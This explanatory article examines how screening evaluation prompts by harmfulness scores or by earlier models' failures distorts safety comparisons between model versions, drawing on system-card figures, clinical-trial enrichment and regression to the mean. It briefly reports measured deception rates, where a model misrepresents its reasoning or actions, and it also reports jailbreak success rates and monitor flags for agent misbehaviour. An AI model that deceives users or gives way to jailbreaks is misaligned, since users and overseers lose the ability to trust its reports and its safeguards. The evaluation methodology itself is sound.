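# How screening evaluation prompts can distort safety comparisons between model versions

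## Comparing two model versions on screened prompts

In AI safety testing, screening means choosing test prompts by a score, such as a rating of how harmful each prompt looks or a record of whether earlier models answered it badly. Developers use screened prompts to compare an older version of a model with a newer one that has had additional safety training to reduce disallowed or harmful outputs. They use the results to support claims that the newer version is safer, or at least no worse. But screening can make two equally safe versions appear to differ, hide a real difference, or in some cases make the safer version look more dangerous.

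A developer starts with a prompt pool, the full collection from which it will pick its test prompts. A prompt can be a single message or a long conversation that stops where the model has to reply. Both versions answer the same test prompts. A grader, which may be a person but is often another language model, checks each answer against the developer's written policy and marks whether it fails. The comparison is the newer version's failure rate minus the older version's. If the older version fails on 30 of 200 prompts and the newer one on 20, the rates are 15% and 10%, and the difference is −5 percentage points.

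OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes such comparisons in system cards, which describe how it tested a new model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, compares each new model with its predecessor, using language models as graders.

The difference between two model versions' failure rates means little unless both were tested on the same prompts and scored by the same grader. The harassment failure rate reported for GPT-5.1 Thinking was 25.1% in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) and 29.4% in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026). Scores from different cards should not be compared, because policies, graders and datasets all change over time, as OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

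Grader mistakes distort the measured failure rate. GPT-5.5 was marked as failing on 13.2% of the prompts about hate, compared with 5.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's score to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations. Grading error is a separate problem from screening, and the definitions below assume the grader is correct.

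### Why developers screen

From a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that a grader would mark about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns, or roughly one in 1,800, as potential violations of the harassment policy. On OpenAI's screened harassment prompts, the same model failed 17.8% of the time, about 300 times as often.

This matters a great deal for the cost of a test. Suppose that safety training halves the failure rate, from a to b, and that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The standard approximation for the number of prompts that each version must answer is

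n ≈ 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

When *a* is 0.056%, *n* is about 84,000 turns, and when *a* is 17.8%, *n* is about 225 prompts. Giving both versions the same prompts can lower both figures, but not nearly enough to close the gap between them. Some estimated rates are even lower than 0.056%. Using a later measurement method, OpenAI estimated the harassment rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 8.6 turns in 100,000, so a random sample of 10,000 turns would contain less than one violation on average.

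An easy test set has a similar defect, because if two versions pass nearly everything, their scores can barely differ. OpenAI reported that its ChatGPT agent scored perfectly in six of eight categories on the company's older Standard evaluation. Test-makers call such a set saturated, and OpenAI moved to a harder one.

### How OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks

The harder set, called Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations that resemble difficult examples from production data, meaning records of real use. The conversations cover several languages, and many have multiple turns. OpenAI made the set hard on purpose by building it "around cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses".

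That phrase describes a screen, because the behaviour of earlier models helped decide which conversations were included. The description doesn't specify which models OpenAI used, how many answers it collected from each, or how far from ideal an answer had to be. "Not yet ideal" is probably a looser standard than a breach of policy. GPT-5.1 Thinking passes 99% of the prompts on nonviolent illicit behaviour, which would be odd if OpenAI had chosen each prompt because that model reliably broke the rules on it.

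The main metric, not_unsafe, is the share of answers that contain nothing the relevant policy disallows. Even an unhelpful refusal passes. The failure rate is one minus this score. By September 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the metric had become the "safe completion rate", which also covers the model's actions. OpenAI runs the test on the model alone, without the product's additional safeguards.

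The following failure rates, in per cent, come from the scores that OpenAI published in April 2026 for GPT-5.5 and for the Thinking versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Type of content | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29.4 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| Violence | 20.0 | 12.3 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| Hate | 19.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 13.2 (translation requests) |
| Self-harm | 7.4 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
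| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 performs on par with GPT-5.4 Thinking and that the regressions in most categories are not statistically significant. It also warned, as it has in later cards, that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic."

The warning is fair, but it concerns absolute failure rates. It should keep readers from concluding that GPT-5.5 produces harassment in 18% of chats, but it does not settle whether the 3.2-point drop between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 on the harassment prompts corresponds to any drop in ordinary use. Readers will naturally use the table to compare versions, as intended. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the scores of earlier models are there "to shed light on relative performance". The comparison would remain intact if screening inflated every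 version's failure rate equally, but whether it does depends on how the screen works.

### The difference on the target and the difference on the screened set

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and an unsafe answer the next. For a prompt x, let p0(x) be the older version's failure probability, meaning the chance that it fails when it generates a new answer to x, and let p1(x) be the newer version's. If p0(x) = 0.3, the older version fails on about three in ten new answers to x.

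The screen gives each prompt a score S(x). Prompts whose score reaches a threshold c, so that S(x) ≥ c, form the screened set.

A safety claim also needs a target distribution, the stated mix of prompts that the claim is about. Next month's chat traffic is one example. A developer worried about determined attackers would choose another mix, and the same two versions could compare differently on it. Once the target is fixed, there are two differences to define:

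Δ(target) = the average of p1(x) − p0(x) over the target distribution

Δ(screened) = the average of p1(x) − p0(x) over the part of the target distribution with S(x) ≥ c

A negative Δ favours the newer version. A safety claim about ordinary use depends on Δ(target), but a test on screened prompts can at best estimate Δ(screened). The distortion is the difference between these two values.

A little algebra locates the gap. Let π be the share of the target distribution that passes the screen, and let Δ(rest) be the average difference on the prompts that do not pass. Then

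Δ(target) = π × Δ(screened) + (1 − π) × Δ(rest)

and therefore

Δ(screened) − Δ(target) = (1 − π) × [Δ(screened) − Δ(rest)]

When the screen is strict, π is tiny, so the developer has left nearly all of the target distribution untested. The overall comparison then depends almost entirely on Δ(rest), and the screened set provides no direct evidence about it.

Screening does not always change which version looks safer. In December 2025 OpenAI used a version of StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), after removing the examples on which all its models had been consistently safe. If both versions have a failure probability near zero on the removed examples, then Δ(rest), the difference between them on those examples, is about zero. The filter then multiplies the overall difference by 1/π, where π is the share of examples kept,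 without changing its sign. The filtered result overstates the difference on the full set but ranks the versions correctly. If the versions differ on the removed examples, the ranking can also be wrong.

The same card reports a rare case in which both differences are visible, at least approximately. It concerns deception, where a model's reply misrepresents its reasoning or what it did. In samples of live traffic before release, OpenAI found deception in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On prompts resembling traffic that had previously elicited deception, the rates were 11.8% and 5.4%. Taking live traffic as the target, Δ(target) is −6.1 points and Δ(screened) is −6.4 points. The relative reductions differ much more, at 79% in live traffic and 54% on the screened prompts, so a reader who applied the screened percentage to live traffic would have underestimated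 the improvement. This is a single comparison for one kind of failure, and the close match in points may be luck.

### Where the screen score comes from

A screening score can be based on the prompt's text alone, the older version's behaviour, or the behaviour of each version under test. Each of these can distort the comparison in a different way.

OpenAI screened prompts by their text when it tested its o1 models in 2024. It started from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. For each category of harmful content, it kept the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest on its moderation classifier, a program that rates text for such content. The card's account appears in a repost, *OpenAI 放大招 12天第一项论文*. S(x) is the classifier's score, and c is the score of the 200th conversation in the category. Neither o1 nor the model it replaced could change S(x)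 by answering differently. However, safety training may change behaviour more on prompts that look harmful than on other prompts, in which case a real difference on the screened set could be a wrong estimate for the target distribution.

The Production Benchmarks are an example of screening on the older version's behaviour, at least where the "existing models" include the baseline version. OpenAI's static jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra is a clearer example. Attacker models wrote its prompts under instructions to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI describes the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol as "expected".

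Sometimes evaluators select prompts using a third model's answers. To test whether answers change with the gender suggested by a user's name, OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini had shown high rates of bias. OpenAI judged these prompts to be about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divided the scores by ten, giving 0.0128 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.00997 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. This correction to the level of the scores assumes that the same factor fits both versions, even though the prompts were selected using GPT-4o-mini's answers rather than theirs.

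Whenever a developer selects prompts because the older version failed on them, some of those failures will have happened by chance. The selected set will also contain the older version's weak spots but not necessarily the newer version's. The comparison can therefore favour the newer version before either has given a fresh answer.

The remaining possibility is that each version's own behaviour decides which of its cases count. This gives two scores, S0 for the older version and S1 for the newer, and two screened sets. A factual accuracy test in the GPT-5.5 card comes close to this. It used conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, so they were already screened on older models' behaviour. The grader then checked the individual claims each version made. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses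 contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

When a screen selects cases based on each version's outputs, the rates for the two versions describe different sets of cases, and a change in what each version contributes to its set can look like a change in safety. Counting flagged outputs over a fixed list of tasks avoids this problem, because every task stays in the denominator for both versions. OpenAI did that when it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing only the flagged outputs, for example by the share that were severe, would bring the problem back.

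## Screening prompts by their text alone

The mildest kind of screen scores each prompt on its wording, before either version answers, using a rule that neither version influenced. For example, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that the makers of HarmEval, a public safety benchmark, filtered their prompts with Perspective API, which rates text for toxic language, at a threshold of 0.7.

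With a screen like this, the comparison is valid for the prompts that pass, because both versions are tested on the same set and neither version's earlier answers affected which prompts were included. If the developer tests every prompt that passes, or a random sample of them, the measured difference equals Δ(screened) on average. The difference may not be the same for prompts below the threshold.

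### Enrichment in clinical trials

Drug companies screen patients for much the same reason that developers screen prompts. If few patients are going to have a stroke, a trial needs thousands of patients to show that a drug prevents strokes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this screening enrichment. Its *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials* (2019) defines the term as using a patient characteristic, chosen in advance, to select people in whom a drug's effect is easier to detect. The characteristic, or marker, might be a genetic mutation or a past heart attack. The drug cannot alter the marker because it predates the treatment.

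Prognostic enrichment selects patients at high risk of the outcome. The FDA expects it to increase the absolute effect and leave the relative effect unchanged. In its example, mortality falls from 10% to 5% in a high-risk group and from 1% to 0.5% in a low-risk group. The drug halves deaths in both groups, but the absolute drop is ten times as large in the high-risk group. A trial in high-risk patients can support the claim that the drug works in such patients. The agency has accepted such trials without requiring studies of broader populations, though the approved use has usually covered only the kind of patient studied. Later trials in lower-risk patients have generally found an effect too, though often a smaller one.

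Predictive enrichment selects patients whom the drug should help more than others, so both the absolute and the relative effect should be larger. If a quarter of patients carry the marker and the drug does nothing for the rest, the average effect among unselected patients is a quarter of the effect among carriers. A trial of unselected patients then needs 16 times as many people as a trial of carriers alone, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. But a trial of carriers alone provides no direct evidence about patients without the marker. The FDA warns that such a trial would overstate the drug's effectiveness in an unselected population. It encourages companies to include some marker-negative patients unless earlier studies or the drug's mechanism make it clear that they will not respond.

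The same marker can predict both a patient's risk and their response to treatment. CONSENSUS, a trial of the heart drug enalapril, enrolled 253 people with very severe heart failure. In the placebo group, 44% died within six months, and the drug cut mortality by 40%. Later trials in less severely ill patients found a smaller relative effect as well as a smaller absolute one, so severity predicted response to the drug as well as risk of death.

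Harmful-looking prompts probably work the same way. A developer picks them for the prognostic reason that failures are common among them. But developers also aim safety training at such prompts, so the newer version may improve more on them than on other prompts, in ratio as well as in percentage points. Treating the screen as purely prognostic would mean applying the same ratio to ordinary prompts, and there may be no basis for that.

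Results from the screened prompts alone can't show whether the difference between model versions depends on the screening score. According to *Latest Developments in "Adaptive Enrichment" Clinical Trial Designs in Oncology*, a trial that enrols only marker-positive patients cannot reveal how well the marker predicts benefit. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* sets a stricter standard, requiring researchers to measure the marker in both treatment groups and formally test whether the treatment's effect varies with it. For prompts, that means running both model versions on prompts above and below the screening threshold.

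The lung cancer trial IPASS shows how much the two sides of a screen can differ. It compared gefitinib, which blocks a growth signal called EGFR, with standard chemotherapy. *Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors for Elderly Patients* reports that, among patients with an EGFR mutation, tumours responded in 71.2% of those on gefitinib and 47.3% of those on chemotherapy. Among patients without a mutation, the rates were 1.1% and 23.5%. The hazard ratio, here the rate of progression or death on gefitinib relative to chemotherapy, was 0.48 in patients with the mutation, according to *Review of EGFR TKIs in Metastatic NSCLC, Including Ongoing Trials*. In patients without it, the ratio was 2.85, according to the trial's own report, *Gefitinib or carboplatin-paclitaxel in pulmonary adenocarcinoma*. The ratio for the whole trial was 0.74, which favoured gefitinib. If IPASS had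 admitted only patients with the mutation, it could not have shown that gefitinib was much worse than chemotherapy for the others.

Even a trial that includes everyone can hide this information if it reports only the selected group and the total. CheckMate 649 tested the drug nivolumab, added to chemotherapy, in stomach cancer and related cancers. The hazard ratio for death was 0.71 in patients with a high level of the marker PD-L1 and 0.80 in all patients, which seems to suggest that everyone benefits. Among patients with a low level, it was 0.94. McShane (2022), in *Finding the (biomarker-defined) subgroup of patients who benefit from a novel therapy*, recommends reporting results for separate groups instead of nested ones. She also wants a reliable estimate for marker-negative patients before a claim is extended to them.

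### A gain on the screened set and a loss in the pool

In IPASS, about 60% of the patients with usable tumour samples had the mutation. A screen for harmful prompts may pass only one prompt in a hundred, so a much smaller reversal among the prompts below the threshold can decide the overall result. Suppose a pool holds 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 score high, and each version answers every prompt once. The expected failures are as follows.

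| Prompts | Number | Older version | Newer version | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) | −10 | 0.5 |
| Low score | 99,000 | 99 (0.1%) | 297 (0.3%) | +0.2 | 3 |
| Whole pool | 100,000 | 299 (0.299%) | 397 (0.397%) | +0.098 | 1.33 |

From the older version to the newer one, failures halve on the screened set but rise by a third in the whole pool. The screen performs reasonably well by the usual standard, since the 1% of prompts with high scores account for two-thirds of the older version's failures. But low-score prompts outnumber high-score ones by 99 to 1, so a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in their failure rate is enough to cancel a 10-point fall in the rate for high-score prompts.

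The loss is also much harder to detect than the gain. Detecting the fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200 screened prompts per version, by the sample-size approximation used earlier, while detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.3% takes about 7,800 low-score prompts per version. A developer who added 200 low-score prompts as a check would see no failures from either version about 45% of the time.

Alignment training, which includes safety training, has produced a reversal of this kind at least once. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to a revolver and "white" to a wallet. Implicit prompts asked it to match the words itself. After alignment, the rate of biased answers to explicit prompts fell from 49.6% to 8.13%. On implicit prompts, where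 random matching would give 50%, the rate rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. A screen that selected prompts openly asking about stereotypes would have captured only the improvement.

The researchers explain that the aligned model seems to treat "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so it does not apply what it learned about race. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the implicit rate was 38.5%. If safety training teaches a model to react to the same surface cues that raise a prompt's screening score, the screened set will contain the prompts on which the training works best.

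This result comes from one model on synthetic word-matching tasks, and a model with no alignment training is a more distant baseline than a product's previous release. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports a milder result for two smaller Llama models, in which explicit bias fell during alignment training while implicit bias stayed roughly stable. In that case, a screened comparison would exaggerate the gain but get its direction right.

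A text screen can also miss an improvement. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trained two otherwise matched models at OpenAI, one to refuse according to the user's apparent intent and the other to keep its own output within the safety policy. They labelled about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts, from the prompt alone, as benign, dual-use (legitimate on its face but open to misuse) or malicious. The second model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others, so a test on malicious prompts alone would have shown no real safety gain.

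When they compared two released models, GPT-5 Thinking and the older o3, safety rose by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, so a screen that kept only malicious prompts would have shown nearly the same gain. The two comparisons don't conflict, because the released models differ in many other ways. But together they make it hard to believe that any standard correction could convert results on high-score prompts into results on low-score ones.

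### Differences, ratios and subsets with no room to change

Whether an effect looks the same on both sides of the threshold depends partly on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use data on a blood-pressure treatment that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in two groups of patients. The treatment lowered the risk from 15 to 9 in 1,000 in the lower-risk group and from 200 to 120 in 1,000 in the higher-risk group. The reduction was therefore about 13 times as large in the higher-risk group (8 percentage points, compared with 0.6), even though the risk ratio was the same.

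The formula for Δ(target) weights each subset's difference by that subset's share of the prompts. Ratios must instead be weighted by each subset's share of the older version's failures. In the worked example, the overall ratio is 0.5 × 200/299 + 3 × 99/299 = 1.33.

A developer cannot skip the low-score prompts, whether it compares the versions by ratio or by difference. Applying the screened ratio of 0.5 to the whole pool predicts about 150 failures, but the true number is 397. Applying the screened difference of −10 points to the low-score prompts predicts a failure rate below zero.

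Counting passes instead of failures, as OpenAI's not_unsafe metric does, also changes how the comparison looks. Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, give a hypothetical exposure that raises the risk of a bad outcome from 70% to 90% in men and from 20% to 30% in women. The ratio of bad outcomes is 1.29 for men and 1.50 for women, so the exposure appears to harm women more. But men's chance of a good outcome falls by two-thirds and women's by only an eighth, which makes the exposure appear to harm men more. Similarly, failures on low-score prompts triple in the worked example, which looks alarming, but the pass rate barely changes, from 99.9% to 99.7%. Shannin and Brumback advise researchers to publish the underlying risks where they can, and that advice would also work here. Readers could calculate any of these measures from four failure rates,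 one for each version on each side of the threshold.

On either scale, a subset that models almost always fail hides change as much as one they almost always pass. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own grader marked 97.4% of answers from 13 models as unsafe. A model at that average could get at most 2.6 points worse. The grader was the main reason for the high rate, since four other graders marked between about 12% and 45% of the same answers as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they ranked the models.

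A screen that leaves little room for scores to differ matters most when the claim is that a newer version is no worse. According to the FDA, a poor prognostic marker makes a trial less efficient at showing that a drug is better, but it won't produce a false finding of effectiveness. In a trial meant to show that a drug is no worse, the same marker can raise the chance of a false success. Likewise, if a screen selects mostly prompts that both versions handle easily, their scores will be close even if the versions differ on other prompts.

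### Classifiers trained on past failures

A prompt's text is often a poor guide to whether it will cause a failure. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. The prompts' original sources labelled 53% of them malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from any of the models. Part of the gap arises because two of the four sources used "malicious" to mean an attempt to override a model's instructions.

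One remedy is to train the classifier on recorded failures. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts and answers, with the harmful answers labeled, and then tested them on new prompts without the answers. They measured how well each classifier ranked the prompts that led to harmful answers above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ordering scores about 0.04. Four of the classifiers scored between 0.04 and 0.30 before training and between 0.38 and 0.51 after it, while the fifth barely changed.

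This change takes the screen out of the mild case, though it is a tempting improvement for a developer. The classifier still reads only the prompt and runs before either version answers, but its training labels record what particular models did. Some of what it learns is general, such as what counts as a harmful answer, but some is specific to those models. Of the 509 prompts that made at least one of the seven models fail, 159 made exactly one fail and only 18 made all seven fail. Successive versions of one model presumably share more weaknesses than models from different companies do. But a family can also have weaknesses of its own, since 43 prompts made all three models in Google's Gemma family fail and none of the other four.

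A text score is independent of the two versions only if its training labels are too. The moderation classifier that OpenAI used to screen WildChat conversations meets this condition if its labels describe the text that people wrote, but not if they describe how the older version replied.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts framed as fiction and 1,000 framed as computer code. The older version fails on 30% of the fiction prompts and 10% of the code prompts, and the newer version fails on 10% of the fiction prompts and 30% of the code prompts. Each fails on 400 of the 2,000, so they are equally safe on this pool. A classifier trained on the older version's failures gets 300 examples from fiction and 100 from code, and learns to score fiction higher. If the screen then keeps only fiction prompts, the newer version looks safer because its failure rate is 20 percentage points lower.

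Collecting new answers or new fiction prompts does not remove this gap, because the newer version really is better at fiction. (Regression to the mean is a separate problem that also arises if the classifier scores the same prompts it was trained on.) If the developer had trained the classifier on the newer version's failures instead, the screen would have kept the code prompts, and the newer version would have looked 20 points more dangerous.

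## Screening prompts by the older version's failures

A classifier trained on the older version's failures biases a comparison indirectly. Developers can also select prompts directly, by keeping those on which the older version failed. This is an easy way to collect hard prompts, but it favours the newer version in two separate ways.

Some of the older version's recorded failures happened by chance, and others reflect weaknesses that the newer version may not share. Running the older version again on the same prompts corrects for the chance failures, but the prompts still over-represent the older version's weaknesses.

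### Failures that do not repeat

Suppose the older version fails on a prompt 30% of the time. The prompt enters the screened set only if the developer happens to see a bad answer. On average, the older version therefore fails on the screened prompts more often during screening than it would if it answered them again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme measurement to be less extreme when measured again.

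The size of the effect depends on how failure probabilities vary across the pool. A Beta distribution is a common assumption, mostly because the algebra is easy. With parameters a and b, its density at failure probability p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and the average failure probability is a/(a + b).

Now let the older version answer a prompt n times and fail k times. The probability of that record is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the original density, which gives

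p^(a+k−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−k−1)

This is a Beta distribution again, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its average is the failure rate to expect on a fresh answer:

expected fresh failure rate = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

If a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, the pool's failure rate is 0.2/2, or 10%. Nearly half the prompts have a failure probability below 1%, and about one in twenty has one above 50%. The developer runs the older version once on every prompt and keeps the prompts that produced failures, so k and n are both 1. The expected failure rate on fresh runs of those prompts is 1.2/3, or 40%.

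The recorded failure rate on the same prompts is 100%, because the developer kept only prompts that the older version failed. If the developer compares those recorded failures with new answers from a "newer version" that is actually the same model, the failure rate seems to drop from 100% to 40%.

The missing failures are in the prompts that the developer threw away, which have an expected fresh failure rate of 0.2/3, or 6.7%. A tenth of the pool at 40% and nine-tenths at 6.7% average out to the original 10%.

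The Beta assumption is only a convenience. A prompt's chance of entering the screened set on one recorded failure is proportional to its own failure probability, so for any distribution

expected fresh failure rate = m + V/m

where m is the average failure probability in the pool and V is its variance. In the example V is 0.03, which gives 0.1 + 0.3 = 40% again. If every prompt failed exactly one time in ten, V would be zero and the fresh rate would fall all the way back to 10%. If a tenth of the prompts always failed and the rest never did, V would be 0.09 and the fresh rate would stay at 100%.

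When failures are rare, a model can fail much less often when retested on the prompts it failed before. Suppose a model fails half the time on 100 prompts in a log of a million conversation turns, and once in 2,000 answers on the other 999,900. The log will contain about 50 failures from the first group and 500 from the second. If the developer builds a test from those 550 prompts, the same model will fail on only about 4.6% of them the next time.

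The overall failure rate in that example, 0.055%, is close to OpenAI's estimate for harassment in GPT-5.5's traffic. But GPT-5.5 failed on far more of OpenAI's screened harassment prompts than the example's 4.6%. Probably either real failures are concentrated in fewer prompts than in the example, or OpenAI used a stricter test than a single bad answer to choose its prompts.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they enrol patients on one high reading. Suppose a trial admits people whose blood pressure is at least 160 mmHg at a single visit, and their readings average 168. A month later the untreated control group averages 158 and the treated group 151. Judged only by the treated group's before and after readings, the drug appears to lower blood pressure by 17 mmHg. But the control group fell by 10 without treatment, so the drug's effect is 7. Subtracting the control group's fall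 is valid because patients were admitted on the same kind of reading and assigned to the groups at random, so both groups regress by the same amount on average.

Comparing the older version's recorded failures with the newer version's answers is like running a trial without a control group. Rerunning the older version on the screened prompts provides that control. In the Beta example, the result would be 40% for both versions, which is correct because the model has not changed.

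### How much luck a recorded failure contains

Regression matters only if many prompts fail some of the time but not always. Before comparing three OpenAI models in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tried out public benchmarks, using 30 questions from each and ten attempts per question. The share of questions that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time was 7% for MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 70% for a set of hard olympiad mathematics problems. A recorded failure would therefore almost always repeat on MMLU-Pro but often might not on the mathematics set. These tests have right answers, so safety prompts could behave differently.

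Other measurements also found little random variation between runs. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o-mini attempted the same 42 instruction-following tasks twice with unchanged instructions, and one outcome changed. It solved four of 30 competition mathematics problems the first time and three the second. In a separate run, editing the instructions changed ten of the 42 outcomes, six for the better and four for the worse.

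*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) covers tasks in which models call software tools, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. Repeated runs barely differed, and changing the prompts moved the results about 11 to 58 times as much as a rerun did.

Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned identical text 98.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Differently worded answers can still get the same safety verdict.

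In their main study, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four published jailbreak methods on five open-weight models. Researchers usually count a jailbreak prompt as successful after one harmful verdict from the grader, but this study required several in a row. In the summary, the success rate falls by up to 30 percentage points when one success is no longer enough. In the detailed results, it falls by 12 to 24 points when the requirement rises from one harmful verdict to ten. The ranking of the attack methods stayed the same.

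The chance variation came from the grader. When the researchers set the grader's temperature to zero, success rates stayed the same however many verdicts they required. With ten required verdicts, one attack's success rate was 86% at temperature zero and 32% at the highest grader temperature they tried. Chance in the grading affects a screen in much the same way as chance in the model's answers, because a borderline answer gets its prompt into the set if the grader happens to mark it as harmful.

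The 12 to 24 points do not measure the share of jailbreaks that were flukes, because requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row is a much stricter standard than one fresh try. An answer that the grader marks as harmful 95% of the time would get ten harmful verdicts in a row only about 60% of the time. The evaluation set also had only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict could move a rate by ten points.

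Attacks that needed ten harmful verdicts to enter the set later passed the ten-verdict test 12 to 30 percentage points more often than attacks that needed only one. The Beta formula predicts the same pattern. With a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, one failure in one try gives an expected failure rate of 40% on new tries, and ten failures in ten tries give 10.2/12, or 85%.

### Weak spots that the newer version does not share

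Suppose chance plays no role, so that each version either always fails or always passes on any given prompt in a pool of 1,000. Both versions fail on 50 of the prompts, only the older version fails on another 50, only the newer version fails on another 50, and neither fails on the remaining 850. Each version fails on 100 prompts in total, so they are equally safe on this pool. But the failure rates the developer measures depend on which prompts it keeps.

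| Prompts kept | Number | Older version fails | Newer version fails | Apparent change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Those the older version failed | 100 | 100% | 50% | −50 |
| Those the newer version failed | 100 | 50% | 100% | +50 |
| Those the older version passed | 900 | 0% | 5.6% | +5.6 |

The newer version looks twice as safe when prompts are screened by the older version's failures, and twice as dangerous when they are screened by its own. As with the fiction and code prompts, collecting fresh answers does not change these figures, because the two versions really do differ on the kept prompts. The error is treating the 100 prompts that the older version failed as a guide to the other 900, where the newer version is worse by just enough to cancel its gain on the 100.

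Screening for the older version's failures excludes every prompt that only the newer version fails. If the older version is certain to fail every prompt in the screened set, the newer version cannot do worse. Even if there were 500 prompts that only the newer version fails, instead of 50, the screened failure rates would still be 100% for the older version and 50% for the newer one, although the newer version would then fail on 55% of the pool.

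Real model updates change which questions a model tends to fail. In their main experiment, Xu and Wu ran 900 benchmark questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. They compared each pair of models on three benchmarks, and in all nine comparisons pass rates reliably rose on some questions and fell on others.

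The closest match to the 50/50/50 example is the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol on IFBench, a set of 300 instruction-following prompts. The overall score fell only 2.0 points, from 62.8% to 60.7%, but Sol did reliably better on 32 prompts and reliably worse on 40. Under a more lenient scoring rule that allows small formatting slips, Sol would lead by 0.7 points, so the two models are close to a tie either way.

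Xu and Wu also drew one answer per prompt at random from each model, as an ordinary evaluation would. On IFBench, GPT-5.4 failed and Sol passed on 32 prompts, and the reverse happened on 31. At their average failure rates, GPT-5.4 fails on about 112 of the 300 prompts and Sol on about 118. So a developer who kept only the prompts GPT-5.4 failed would have scored Sol about 29 points higher than GPT-5.4, while one who kept only the prompts Sol failed would have scored Sol about 26 points lower.

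Some of that gap is luck. Across the nine comparisons, 221 single answers flipped from wrong to right. The 50 repeated tries confirmed a reliable improvement in 120 of those cases, showed no meaningful change in 25, were inconclusive in 66, and showed a reliable decline in 10.

These tests measure ability, so they show only that successive versions can have different weak spots. Safety failures could shift more or less than these results do. Xu and Wu also picked benchmarks that left the models room to change, and they warn that their shares do not describe arbitrary workloads. However, they chose whole benchmarks instead of single questions and left the trial answers out of the main analysis, so lucky or unlucky answers in the trial run could not feed into the results.

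In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar pattern in small open-weight Llama and Qwen models. Questions on which the earlier version scored low mostly improved, and questions on which it scored high mostly got worse. This is partly because a score near the bottom of the scale has little room to fall. But that can't explain why the two families' updates shifted their weak spots to different subjects. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and better in law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite.

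Luck and weak spots usually occur together, and trying to reduce one can increase the other. In the Beta pool, both versions fail 10% of the time overall. Suppose the newer version has exactly the older version's failure probability on a random half of the prompts. On the other half, training has reshuffled the probabilities, so the older version's results don't help predict the newer version's. The newer version's expected failure rate on the screened set is then 5 percentage points plus half the older version's fresh rate.

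| Entry rule for the older version | Recorded rate | Older version, fresh | Newer version, fresh | Drop due to luck (points) | Drop due to weak spots (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed 1 of 1 | 100% | 40% | 25% | 60 | 15 |
| Failed 3 of 3 | 100% | 64% | 37% | 36 | 27 |
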